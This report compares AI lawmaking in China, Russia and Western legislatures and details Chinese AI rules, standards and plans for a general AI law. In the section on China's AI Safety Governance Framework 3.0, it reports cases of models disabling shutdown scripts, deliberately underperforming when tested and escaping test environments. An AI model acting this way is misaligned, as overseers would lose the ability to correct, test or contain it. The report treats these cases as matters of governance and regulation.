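# How legislators in China and Russia deal with AI risk, compared with Western legislatures

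## Who makes law on AI in China, Russia and the West?

China's national legislature is the National People's Congress (NPC). Russia's is the Federal Assembly, which has a lower house, the State Duma, and an upper house, the Federation Council. In July 2026 Russia passed a short framework law on artificial intelligence (AI), which sets definitions and powers and leaves most duties to later government decisions. China has no general AI law yet, but its legislature has amended existing laws to deal with AI. In November 2026 it also ratified the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an international body that China proposed.

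The legislatures of the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom work differently from those of China and Russia, and from one another. In all five systems, though, officials write much of the binding detail of AI law without a further vote by the legislature, so identifying who makes that law also requires looking at the rules written after a bill passes.

### Three meanings of "AI risk"

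Lawmakers use "AI risk" to mean at least three things. *Misuse* is deliberate harm by a person using AI, such as cloning a voice to commit fraud or seeking help to break into a network or make a weapon. *Harm to users or public order* is damage a product does in ordinary operation, such as bad medical advice or a child's dependence on a chatbot. Some governments also count false or politically unwelcome content in this category. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, restrict or shut down an AI system.

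These risks call for different laws. Criminal penalties can deter misuse, and product rules such as labels and complaint procedures can reduce harm to users. Neither does much about loss of control. The usual proposals for that are testing before release and special duties for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Translation makes it harder to tell which risk a legislator means. The Chinese word *anquan* and the Russian *bezopasnost* both cover "safety" and "security", so a deputy who calls for AI *anquan* may have in mind leaked data, banned content or a system that no one can switch off, and usually only the context shows which.

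### China: the plan, the three readings and the ministries

The full NPC began its current term with 2,977 deputies and meets for about ten days each March. Its Standing Committee of about 175 members enacts the vast majority of national laws, according to the *FAQs* of NPC Observer, a website that tracks the legislature. The committee normally meets every second month for three to five days. The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), an advisory body that makes proposals but passes no laws, meets alongside the NPC in March.

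In China, a bill usually begins as an entry in a five-year plan. NPC Observer's *China 14th NPC Five-Year Legislative Plan* (2023) reports that the current plan, which the Standing Committee released in September 2023, has 130 projects in its two higher-priority categories, and that such plans need approval from the Communist Party's central leadership. A place in the plan matters more than it used to. NPC Observer's *Analysis of 13th NPCSC Legislative Plan Pt. 2* (2020) counted at least twenty major bills from outside the plan in each of three earlier terms, but only six in the term that ended in 2018.

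Each project has a lead drafter, most often an agency of the State Council (China's cabinet), an NPC committee or the Standing Committee's own legal staff. Drafting can take years because the drafter must consult other agencies and settle their objections. A government bill then needs the State Council's approval before it goes to the legislature. There, the Council of Chairpersons, which leads the Standing Committee, decides when to put the bill on the agenda.

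By default, the Standing Committee considers a bill at three sessions. At the first, the drafter explains the text and members discuss it in small groups. Between sessions, the legal staff and the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee collect comments, normally including public comments over at least 30 days, and revise the draft. A bill needs a majority of all members to pass. The president, who has no veto, then signs an order promulgating the law. NPC Observer's guide puts the average time from first review to passage at about ten months, based on 51 bills. Contentious bills take longer. Wan (2026) writes in *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation* that the property law went through seven Standing Committee deliberations before the full NPC took it up.

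The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) lets members shorten the process by voting after two sessions if they broadly agree. They may vote after one session in an emergency, or if they broadly agree on a narrow bill or a partial amendment. An amendment adding a few sentences on AI to an existing statute can qualify for the one-session route, which would be much harder to justify for a general AI law.

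The Party remains involved after the plan is set. Article 3 of the same law places legislation under Party leadership, and Wan, who directs the NPC's library, says this leadership covers the whole procedure. In practice, the Standing Committee must seek instructions from Party leaders on major issues that arise while a bill is pending, and NPC Observer considers the committee unlikely to deviate from them.

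Even so, Chinese lawmaking is not reliably fast. The political scientist Rory Truex found that 48% of laws missed the period set in the legislative plan and that about 12% took more than ten years. In the abstract, reprinted in NPC Observer's *Scholarship Highlight* (2018), Truex attributes the variation to divisions within the ruling coalition and sudden bursts of public attention.

Ministries can act sooner, and their departmental rules impose most of the AI-specific duties on Chinese companies. A ministry or agency drafts the rule, a ministerial meeting decides on it, and the head of the ministry signs it before it is published in the official gazette. Several ministries can issue a rule jointly if its subject crosses departmental lines. Legislators do not vote on these rules. The issuing ministry reports each rule to the State Council within 30 days, and the State Council may change or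 annul it. The State Council's own regulations go on file with the Standing Committee, which can annul those that conflict with a law.

China's Legislation Law bars ministries from adding to the obligations of citizens or companies without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. Even a vague sentence about AI in a statute can therefore matter in practice, because a ministry can later cite it as the basis for detailed duties. Only a law can create a crime or set its punishment.

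### Russia: three readings and then the decrees

Russian bills can come from the president, the government, the Federation Council and its individual members, Duma deputies, regional legislatures and, within their own fields, the two highest courts. Every bill starts in the Duma, where it needs 226 of 450 votes. The first reading deals with the bill's basic provisions, as The Moscow Times' *How Bill Becomes Law in Russia* explains. Deputies settle amendments at the second and vote on the finished text at the third.

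Russia's constitution sets short deadlines for the later steps, according to the English text on the Russian Supreme Court's website. The Duma sends the law to the Federation Council within five days. The council then has fourteen days, and on most subjects the law counts as approved if the council does not act. The president has another fourteen days to sign or reject it. Two thirds of the Duma can override the Federation Council, and two thirds of each house can override the president.

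The Federation Council and the president stopped 30% of the bills that the Duma of 1995–2000 passed, according to *Emergency law-making*, an analysis of official Duma data by Borovikova, Smirnova and colleagues. Since 2003 the share has not exceeded 1%. The Duma of 2016–2021 adopted 2,673 laws, and only two of the bills it passed later failed. The next Duma adopted 2,980 laws in five years, according to Meduza's *Russian State Duma speaker Volodin closes parliament's eighth session* (2026).

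A bill can change substantially at its second reading. Borovikova and colleagues found that the length of a bill's text changed by a median of 32% between registration and publication. The median gap between second and third readings was one or two days, which leaves journalists and outside experts almost no time to react.

In July 2025, a ban on searching for extremist material online was added to a seven-page Russian bill on cargo transport just before its second reading, and so largely escaped public discussion, as Ivanov, Pleshanova and colleagues (2025) recount in *Юридическая хроника* ("Legal Chronicle"). Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) reported that a 2023 bill on electronic military call-up went from its first public mention to its third reading in 20 hours and 40 minutes. The first-reading version of a Russian AI bill may therefore differ from what becomes law.

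Once signed, a Russian framework law typically requires the cabinet or a ministry to set the criteria, lists and procedures needed to apply it, which they do by decree or order. The president can also issue binding decrees, provided they do not contradict federal law. The Duma does not vote on any of these decrees or orders. In a law like the AI act of 2026, the powers given to the government can matter more than the duties the law spells out.

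### The US Congress, the EU institutions and the UK Parliament

Any member of the US Congress can introduce a bill, and most bills die in committee. To become law, a bill must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate in identical form. A contested bill usually needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. The president can then veto the bill, but Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Federal agencies write regulations under powers granted by Congress, and companies can challenge those regulations in court. Presidents also direct agencies through executive orders, which don't require a vote in Congress.

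The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, each amend the proposal and must agree on a single text, which they usually reach in closed talks with the Commission. The Commission then adds technical detail through further acts, some of which Parliament or the Council can block.

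The British system gives the executive more control than either of these. The government drafts most of the bills that pass and normally has a majority in the House of Commons. Both Houses can usually amend a bill (Institute for Government, *How are bills amended by parliament?*), but the government is rarely defeated on amendments, and members have few staff to help write them (Institute for Government, *The legislative process*, 2022). Ministers also make detailed rules under powers that earlier acts gave them. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, has criticised the government for seeking broad new powers of this kind late in a bill's passage because it had not yet worked out its policy.

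Having the executive write bills and fill in the details later is therefore not unique to China or Russia. But the losing side has more recourse in Washington, Brussels and London, where it can vote no in large numbers, publish its objections, go to an independent court and campaign to replace the majority.

### Work other than passing laws

Legislatures also hold hearings, question ministers, amend bills and draw attention to warnings. A US congressional committee can compel witnesses to testify, usually on camera. China's Legislation Law provides for hearings on bills that cause major disagreement and for expert meetings on technical questions, with the results going to the Standing Committee. In Russia both houses may hold hearings, and the government reports to the Duma every year. Ministers also answer questions in a session called "Government hour". At one such session in March 2019,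 the Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, asked the economy minister hard questions, an episode that Riddle's *Volodin's Duma Cabinet 2.0* treats as unusual.

Chinese deputies can make proposals of their own in two ways. Thirty deputies together can submit a bill, but these bills often contain no draft text and almost never reach the agenda. The NPC's leadership sends each bill to a committee, which asks the relevant ministries for their views. A single deputy can file a "suggestion", to which the agency concerned must reply.

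Deputies submitted 268 bills in 2025, and Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* describes what happened to several. The National Data Administration declined to endorse a proposed Data Resource Law because it said existing policy already covered the law's aims, and the committee agreed. Two ministries and a Party office thought it was time for a law on agricultural insurance, the financial regulator disagreed, and the committee promised to push for one. Deputies propose an AI law every year, but the 2025 committee reports contained nothing new on these proposals. The bills mainly produce information, since a ministry has to state its position and the public can sometimes read it.

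### How much influence do legislators have?

Votes in the NPC are poor evidence of who makes law. When the NPC closed its session on 12 March 2026, deputies approved the Standing Committee's work report by 2,757 votes to 2, with 3 abstentions. In the tallies that Changhao (2026) compiled, the Supreme People's Court's report drew the most dissent, with only about 2% voting against or abstaining. The full NPC has never rejected an item on its agenda. The Standing Committee has voted down one bill in its history, an amendment to the Highway Law, and indefinitely shelved four others. Any bargaining over a bill ends before the vote, so a near-unanimous result doesn't show how much members disputed the text, or whether they read it.

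Truex looked for the influence of China's NPC deputies in the proposals they made public between 2008 and 2012, comparing them, province by province, with survey data on what residents cared about. The two matched fairly well on ordinary subjects. In the conclusion to *Making Autocracy Work*, Truex (2016) calls this "representation within bounds", meaning that deputies pass on grievances about non-sensitive matters but stay loyal on whatever is central to one-party rule.

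Deputies' incentive to make proposals comes from the Party above them. Among deputies with similar backgrounds, those who kept their seats had made 20–50% more public proposals than those who did not. This is a correlation, and energetic deputies may have other qualities that the Party likes. Truex also drew a random sample of opinions from the provincial congress of Hainan and judged that roughly half had a tangible effect on policy. This figure describes only Hainan's congress, though it is sometimes misreported as a finding about the NPC. None of the proposals in the Hainan data called for political reform.

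The political scientist Ben Noble studied whether bills change inside the Duma and, if so, who changes them. He compared the original and final texts of 837 bills that the president or government had submitted and that became law between 2008 and 2013. *Russia*, an article for The Conversation, reports that amendment was normal and sometimes drastic. One two-page bill on registering aircraft grew to 65 pages, much of it tax law.

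Earlier researchers had credited such changes to legislators. Noble (2020), in *Authoritarian Amendments*, argues from statistical analysis and case studies that they can come from disputes within the executive. A minister who lost the argument in cabinet, or who learned of a bill only when it reached the Duma, seeks changes while the bill is in parliament, and deputies approve whatever the officials agree on. The method leaves out bills that never became law, and a large change in wording may be a small change in policy. The data also end well before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, after which near-unanimous votes on important government bills became the rule.

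Something similar happens in China. During the revision of the Environmental Protection Law, the environment ministry learned from the published draft that an NPC committee had weakened its proposals. The ministry published a detailed critique, found allies, and won significant changes before the law passed in 2014. The legislature gave the ministry a second chance to influence the law, and the ministry could use it because the draft was public.

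Both lines of research suggest watching agencies at least as closely as deputies on AI. If a Chinese or Russian AI bill changes between drafts, a dispute between a security body and an economic ministry is a more likely cause than a revolt by lawmakers. Truex's findings also suggest that deputies can probably warn about fraud and harm to children safely, but almost certainly cannot criticize state surveillance. Whether they can warn about loss of control probably depends on whether the leadership has already raised it.

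### What outsiders can and cannot see

Much of the deliberation in both countries is private. The Duma broadcasts its plenary sessions, but its committees decide in private which amendments to recommend, and the Duma's website has no record of the discussion. In China, Standing Committee members hold their discussions in small groups, and official accounts report only fragments. After the March 2026 session, Changhao noted that the NPC had not released several of the formal reports that should accompany new laws, although its own rules require timely publication.

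State media provide little of the missing information. On 4 November 2026 the Council of Chairpersons heard a report on the deliberation of the WAICO agreement and reviewed a draft decision to ratify it. *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, records these steps but does not indicate what any member asked or doubted.

Public statements are imperfect evidence of what legislators think, because people make them for effect. A Chinese deputy who warns about AI at the annual session in March may mean it, may want another term, or may be repeating a line that the leadership has already approved. Russian deputies have reason to please the Kremlin, and a US senator who questions a technology executive on camera is also thinking of voters. Written replies from ministries and changes between published drafts are better evidence of influence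 than speeches, because someone with authority had to accept them. If the public record doesn't mention loss of control over AI, members may never have discussed it, or they may have done so in a closed meeting.

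## Which Chinese rules already bind AI developers, and what part did the legislature play?

Ministries and agencies wrote all the national rules that impose duties specifically on Chinese AI companies. The legislature contributed earlier and less directly, by passing the cybersecurity and data statutes that the agencies cite as their authority. Most of the penalties also come from those statutes.

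The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, is the lead agency. It issued each of the five sets of rules below jointly with other bodies. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace, so it answers to Party leaders as well as to the State Council.

| Subject | In force since | Issuers besides the CAC | Legal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Industry and police ministries, market regulator | Departmental rule |
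| Deep synthesis | January 2023 | Industry and police ministries | Departmental rule |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Planning commission, broadcasting regulator, and the education, science, industry and police ministries | Departmental rule |
| Labelling of AI content | September 2025 | Industry and police ministries, broadcasting regulator | Agency notice, one step below a departmental rule |
| Human-like AI services | July 2026 | Planning commission, industry and police ministries, market regulator | Departmental rule |

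### From news feeds to AI companions

The 2022 rules cover systems that choose what users see, such as video feeds, search rankings and shopping suggestions. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, set out the main duties in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* ("A Panorama of China's AI Regulations"). Providers must let users switch off personalised recommendations and must explain the basic logic behind them. They may not use a customer's preferences or buying habits to charge unreasonably different prices, and they must offer a restricted mode for minors.

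A provider whose algorithm can sway public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm with the CAC. Later rules repeat this test, which is the closest thing in Chinese law to a threshold for stricter supervision of AI. The test depends on how much a service could influence the public, not on the capability of the underlying model.

Chinese regulators use "deep synthesis" to mean generating or altering text, voices, music, images and virtual people. The 2023 rules on it extend the filing duty to technical supporters, meaning companies that supply the technology for someone else's app. Providers must label output that could mislead the public. If a tool edits faces or voices, the provider must prompt users to get consent from the person whose face or voice is being edited.

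The generative AI rules followed in August 2023 and remain the core of the system. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, has an English text titled *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the *producer* of online content, so a company answers for what its chatbot writes. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bars content that incites subversion or separatism, along with terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. It also requires them to take measures against discrimination and to respect privacy, reputation and intellectual property. Services based abroad must comply too, and under Article 20 the CAC can ask other authorities to take technical measures against those that don't.

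The 2025 labelling measures require providers to add a label that people can see or hear and to write a hidden one into the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute content check the metadata and flag material that appears to be AI-generated. A mandatory national standard sets the format of the labels. The measures were issued as an attachment to an agency notice, so they have a lower formal rank than the other four sets of rules, but companies must still follow them.

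The newest rules cover AI that imitates a human personality. The CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. Five bodies issued the final text as Order No. 21 on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July, according to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026).

The agencies loosened the draft in two ways before issuing the final rules. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the research group Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, compares the two texts article by article. The draft covered human-like AI in general, while the final rules apply only to services offering continuous emotional interaction, with exceptions for tutoring bots and office assistants. The draft also required a human to take over the conversation in an emergency, such as when a user talks about suicide. The final rules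 instead require companies to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact, which is much cheaper for a service with millions of users.

Protections for children, however, became stricter than in the draft. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners, relatives or other simulated intimate relationships. They need parental consent for users under 14, and they must build several modes for different ages instead of the draft's single "minor mode". Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) also lists safety assessments, measures against addiction and extra protection for elderly users among companies' duties.

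This mixture of loosening and tightening fits a longer pattern. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that Chinese AI policy has moved between control and growth since 2017, depending on how the leadership sees the country's technological and economic position. The CAC has also consulted on further draft rules, for digital humans, as 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) note in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* ("The Main Line of Regulation and Compliance Boundaries for Human-like AI").

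All five sets of rules concentrate on services and content. Research falls under separate ethics review measures, which the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued on 2 April 2026. Universities, research institutes and companies must now set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they start, and certain high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the ministry deleted that phrase. Much still depends on supporting standards for how reviewers should assess risk, which state-affiliated institutes have not yet finished.

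### Where the penalties come from

The agencies' own penalties are light. Under the 2022 rules, a company that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,400 to $14,000. The generative AI measures contain no fines of their own. Under Article 21, regulators first apply the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress. If those laws do not cover the violation, regulators can issue warnings, public criticism and correction orders, then suspend the service if the company refuses to comply or the case is serious. The deep synthesis and labelling rules also rely on existing laws.

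Chinese law lets ministries create only warnings, public criticism and small fines through departmental rules, so heavier sanctions need a statute. The Personal Information Protection Law, which the Standing Committee passed in 2021, allows fines of up to 5% of a company's annual turnover. Chatbot companies probably fear suspension most, since a service that is offline for a month loses its users to a competitor.

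Criminal penalties also depend on the legislature. In a Shanghai case described in People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*, a court sentenced one person to four years in prison and another to 18 months for developing an AI app that produced obscene content for profit. They appealed.

### An example: launching a chatbot

Suppose a company in Chengdu has trained its own language model and wants to offer a general-purpose chatbot to the mainland public. It would go through roughly these steps.

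1. Its ethics committee reviews the project before work begins. If the project falls in a high-risk category, outside experts review it again.
2. It checks its training data. The data must come from lawful sources and respect intellectual property, and personal information needs consent or another legal basis. If people label data by hand, the company writes clear rules for them, trains them and spot-checks their work.
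3. It tests the model. The usual template is a 2024 document on basic security requirements by TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which lists 31 risks and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. It should also refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of acceptable questions, so a chatbot that avoids every delicate subject fails too.
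4. It submits its security assessment and files with the CAC, normally through the provincial office, and registers its algorithm. On paper this is a filing. In practice it works much like a licence, because the CAC can send the application back and a company that launches anyway risks suspension. A company that builds on another firm's already filed model usually has a lighter procedure.
5. It adds visible and hidden labels to the output.
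6. It prepares the service for users: a service agreement, a public description of whom the product is for, a complaints channel with stated deadlines, and measures to keep minors from becoming dependent on it.
7. If the chatbot will act as a companion, it builds the age-specific modes and the emergency procedures that the 2026 rules require.

The duties continue after launch. When the company finds illegal content, it must stop generating that content, retrain or adjust the model, and report to the authorities. It must also keep records and act against users who break the law with its product. Inspectors can ask it to explain where its training data came from, how it labelled the data and how its algorithms work.

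The 2023 measures do not tie any of these duties to training compute or require evidence that people can shut the model down. Article 2 also exempts companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory could therefore train a very capable model and run it internally without filing it.

In an article in *Science*, Chinese legal scholars and staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek said the exemptions for research and open-source release were good for innovation, but suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models. They had in mind "extreme risks" from misuse of open models, according to AI Safety in China's summary of the article.

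### What the legislature itself has done

On 28 October 2025 the Standing Committee amended the Cybersecurity Law, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. A new Article 20, in the law's chapter on support and promotion, commits the state to support AI research, data and computing power, improve ethical guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight. It also encourages the use of AI in cybersecurity. AI Safety in China points out that the article creates no new obligations for developers and doesn't address specific dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks.

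Article 20 could still matter later, because ministries can now cite a statute that names AI. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law when it issued the rules on human-like services in April 2026. But it had also cited that law in 2023, before the amendment, so the citation is weak evidence that Article 20 has changed anything. In the short run, companies probably care more about another part of the amendment, which raised the law's maximum fine to 10 million yuan for the most serious violations. The generative AI measures rely on this law for penalties, so the increase can apply to AI companies even though it doesn't mention them.

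On 25 August 2026 the Standing Committee took up a second bill, a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that includes a chapter on autonomous vehicles, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports. Justice Minister He Rong explained the draft on behalf of the State Council, according to People's Daily (2026), so this bill also came from the executive. Traffic law assumes a person is driving, and a ministry can't change a statute by departmental rule. If the chapter passes, legislators will have voted on detailed safety law for one use of AI, which they have not done for chatbots or frontier models.

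It is unclear whether the November 2026 amendments to the Emergency Response Law mention AI. TC260 released the detailed public guidance on AI emergencies in September 2025. It sorts incidents into harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and grades them on four levels. The most serious level includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Under the guidance, companies should prepare response teams, run drills and notify regulators of significant incidents. The guidance has no category for an AI system that escapes human control.

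### The Safety Governance Framework and loss of control

The fullest official Chinese discussion of loss of control is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 writes under the CAC's guidance and has revised every September since 2024. The first version raised the possibility of future AI acquiring resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware and competing with people for control. The 2025 version, Framework 2.0, added that this could follow a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It also introduced a governing principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

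Framework 2.0 also warns of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, but the danger here is misuse by people who obtain that knowledge. Carnegie Endowment (2025) highlights this warning as part of a deeper discussion of catastrophic risks. On the broader principle, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping technology under human control. Wang called this a "major leap" in governance, China Daily (2025) reported.

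Framework 2.0 is non-binding guidance from a standards committee, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. It gains influence when officials build its ideas into national standards and sector rules, which companies use to grade their own products. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the yearly updates let the CAC keep shaping AI policy through TC260 without issuing new binding rules.

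On 14 September 2026, TC260 replaced version 2.0 with its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which treats loss of control as a less distant scenario. It describes reported cases in which models disabled shutdown scripts to finish a task, deliberately performed badly when they detected a test, and broke out of an isolated test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. The preface also calls for vigilance about AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control.

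An appendix on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, gives more practical guidance. Each agent should have its own identity and only the access it needs, and a person should approve high-risk actions. When an organisation retires an agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials and clear out leftover processes. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* ("China's Chilling AI Risk Warning, and What Should We Do?") compares this to managing an employee from hiring to departure.

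Guidance on agents also seems closest to becoming binding. On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued guidelines that name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the guidelines, developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. China has since begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. If the standard keeps those provisions, it will turn part of the framework's advice into a legal duty.

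AI Safety in China reported in a later issue that a major state-affiliated Chinese think tank had acknowledged the risk of losing control of human-level AI, but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The think tank made that assessment before the incidents in Framework 3.0 and might rank the risk higher today.

### The standards announced in November 2026

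On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a senior official at the National Development and Reform Commission (the planning body that co-signed several of the rules above), announced safety standards and ethical guidelines covering AI systems from development to operation. Wang said developers and operators would have to strengthen their risk management and openly disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The commission also promised faster legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* ("China Plans to Issue a Set of Standards on AI Management"), a Vietnamese news report.

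Standards that start at the development stage would be new, and could reach models that the 2023 measures exempt because nobody has offered them to the public. Disclosure would also go beyond the present system, in which companies report problems mainly to regulators. How much disclosure would change depends on whether "openly" means that outside researchers and foreign governments can read the reports, or only that companies must be candid with the authorities.

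So far this announcement binds no company. Wang also promised a transition period, regular reviews to remove provisions that no longer work, and industry-specific sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision with some room for error. A standard becomes compulsory only if the state designates it as mandatory or a binding rule refers to it, and the announcement did not specify which of the planned standards would be compulsory. The planned general AI law could settle this.

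In late November 2026 the National Data Administration published draft opinions that would give companies an incentive to comply. A company that had followed the law and taken reasonable precautions could use this to reduce or avoid liability for its AI's output. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026) ("National Data Administration Plans to Improve Data Rules to Support AI Innovation") reports that, under the draft, companies should prevent threats to national security, breaches of privacy and copyright, and output at odds with "mainstream values".

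### Is this safety or political control?

Critics of Chinese AI regulation often argue that it protects the Party from its citizens in the name of safety. Much in the texts supports this view. Article 4 of the generative AI measures begins by requiring adherence to socialist values and prohibiting subversive content. The strictest duties before release apply to services that could sway opinion or mobilise people, so a chatbot with political reach faces more scrutiny than a specialised model that can design proteins. Some enforcement also fits the critics' argument. In September 2025, the police ministry announced the detention of a man in Jiangsu province who had used AI to fabricate a story that two officials had been punished for disciplinary violations.

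But the objection does not hold for the rules as a whole. The ban on virtual partners for minors has no obvious political purpose, and neither do the duty to respond when a user talks of suicide, the limits on price discrimination or the right to switch off recommendations. Western legislators worry about the same things. Labelling can serve both user protection and political control, since a label that exposes a cloned voice in a fraud also helps a censor trace a satirical video. Most of these provisions deal with harm to users, and a smaller number with misuse.

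Official vocabulary makes the two aims hard to separate. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* observes that "controllability" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The meaning of "loss of control" also varies. The CAC's December 2025 draft on human-like services, a text about companion apps, aimed to prevent "abuse and loss of control". Framework 3.0 lists ideological threats alongside rogue agents, and classes supply-chain disruption caused by foreign export controls as a safety risk inherent to AI. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium, argues in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but does not accept that its own progress is the problem, and the framework's contents fit her reading well.

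The system's political origins may even help with safety, because the CAC could use its existing powers to demand tests for dangerous capabilities. It can already make a company test a model, hand over the results, explain its training data and suspend a service. But it would need better tests first. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in September 2026 that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails, as reported in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework Focuses On") on China National Radio's website (央广网).

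The harder problem is timing, because the CAC mainly checks a model when a company wants to offer it to the public. The breakouts that TC260 describes in Framework 3.0 happened during testing, which the 2023 measures don't cover if the model has no public users. Of the binding rules, only the ethics review clearly covers testing, and it relies on a committee that the company appoints or an outside centre that it hires.

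## Why does China still have no general AI law, and what is being prepared?

Most of China's current AI rules do not cover models that companies train and test without offering them to the public. A general AI law could extend official checks to these models. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work on such a law, but by early December 2026 it had not published a draft. Officials promised several times in 2026 to speed up the work, but they gave no date for a bill, and some of the promises covered only research.

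### In and out of the plans

Each year the State Council publishes a plan of the bills it intends to send to the legislature. According to DigiChina, the AI law first appeared in the 2023 plan, a few months after ChatGPT became famous. The 2023 and 2024 plans listed it among drafts in preparation, but the 2025 plan left it out. In October 2025, the Standing Committee added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development* (Werner, 2025) described the amendment as a strategic shift away from a separate AI law.

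That now looks premature, because the State Council and the Standing Committee both included AI in the legislative plans they released on 11 May 2026. In the preface to its plan, the State Council wrote that "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence will be accelerated", according to the translation in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The State Council also promised better laws on data, computing power, algorithms, supply chains and the most important uses of AI.

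The lists after the preface don't include the AI law. The State Council named 14 drafts that it would submit to the Standing Committee in 2026, none of them about AI, and 28 more that it was preparing to submit, including a telecommunications law and a law on cybercrime. The State Council now writes about the AI law with more urgency, but it hasn't returned it to the list where it appeared in 2023 and 2024.

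The legislature's own plan is just as cautious. The NPC Standing Committee (2026) scheduled 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first review. AI comes lower down, under "preparatory projects". The committee named 22 laws to write or revise in that category, then added unnamed "legislative projects" on public finance, support for agriculture, online abuse and "the healthy development of artificial intelligence". It asked the "relevant parties" to proceed with "research and drafting" and said it would arrange review "depending on circumstances". The wording leaves open whether the result will be one AI law or several narrower ones.

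Other official statements from 2026 differ mainly in the verbs they use. On 9 March the Standing Committee's chairman, Zhao Leji, told the full NPC that the committee would step up *research* on AI legislation. In the same speech he promised to *formulate* a financial law and a law against cross-border corruption within the year, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). Three days later Justice Minister He Rong said the government would accelerate research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). The Justice Ministry coordinates drafting across the government, so it would have to manage the bill.

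On 27 May a vice justice minister, Wu Zeng, went slightly further, promising to speed up the "research and advancement" of comprehensive AI legislation (China Central Television, 2026). On 31 July the technology site ITHome (2026) reported in a headline that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, would speed up the "AI Law". A monthly digest by the law firm Merits & Tree (2026) recorded the same pledge. However, the remarks ITHome reported from the commission's spokesman, Jiang Yi, were about risk monitoring, early warning, emergency response and keeping AI development under human direction, not about the law.

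In the clearer statement of 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, who also announced the new safety standards that day, said China would move faster on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Wang called this legislation the "four beams and eight pillars" of a legal system for AI, an idiom for the frame of a house. Caixin (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, added that the country still had no national law specifically on AI.

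The project most likely returned because of a Party decision. China Daily reported that in October 2025 the Central Committee adopted recommendations for the next five-year plan that call for stronger "law-based governance" of science and technology. The Standing Committee's plan for 2026 cites the same Party meeting as a source of instructions. A Party decision would also explain why several institutions began using similar phrases within a few months.

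### What the words commit officials to

Chinese planning documents use a small set of terms for how far a bill has got, and English-language headlines often blur them.

| Term | What it commits officials to | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Studying whether and how to legislate, with no text or deadline | AI, in the March work report |
| Preparation | Working on a bill that can move up when it is ready, with no promise of a review | AI, in the Standing Committee's plan |
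| Submission | A named agency finishes a bill and the State Council sends it to the Standing Committee that year | Revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law |

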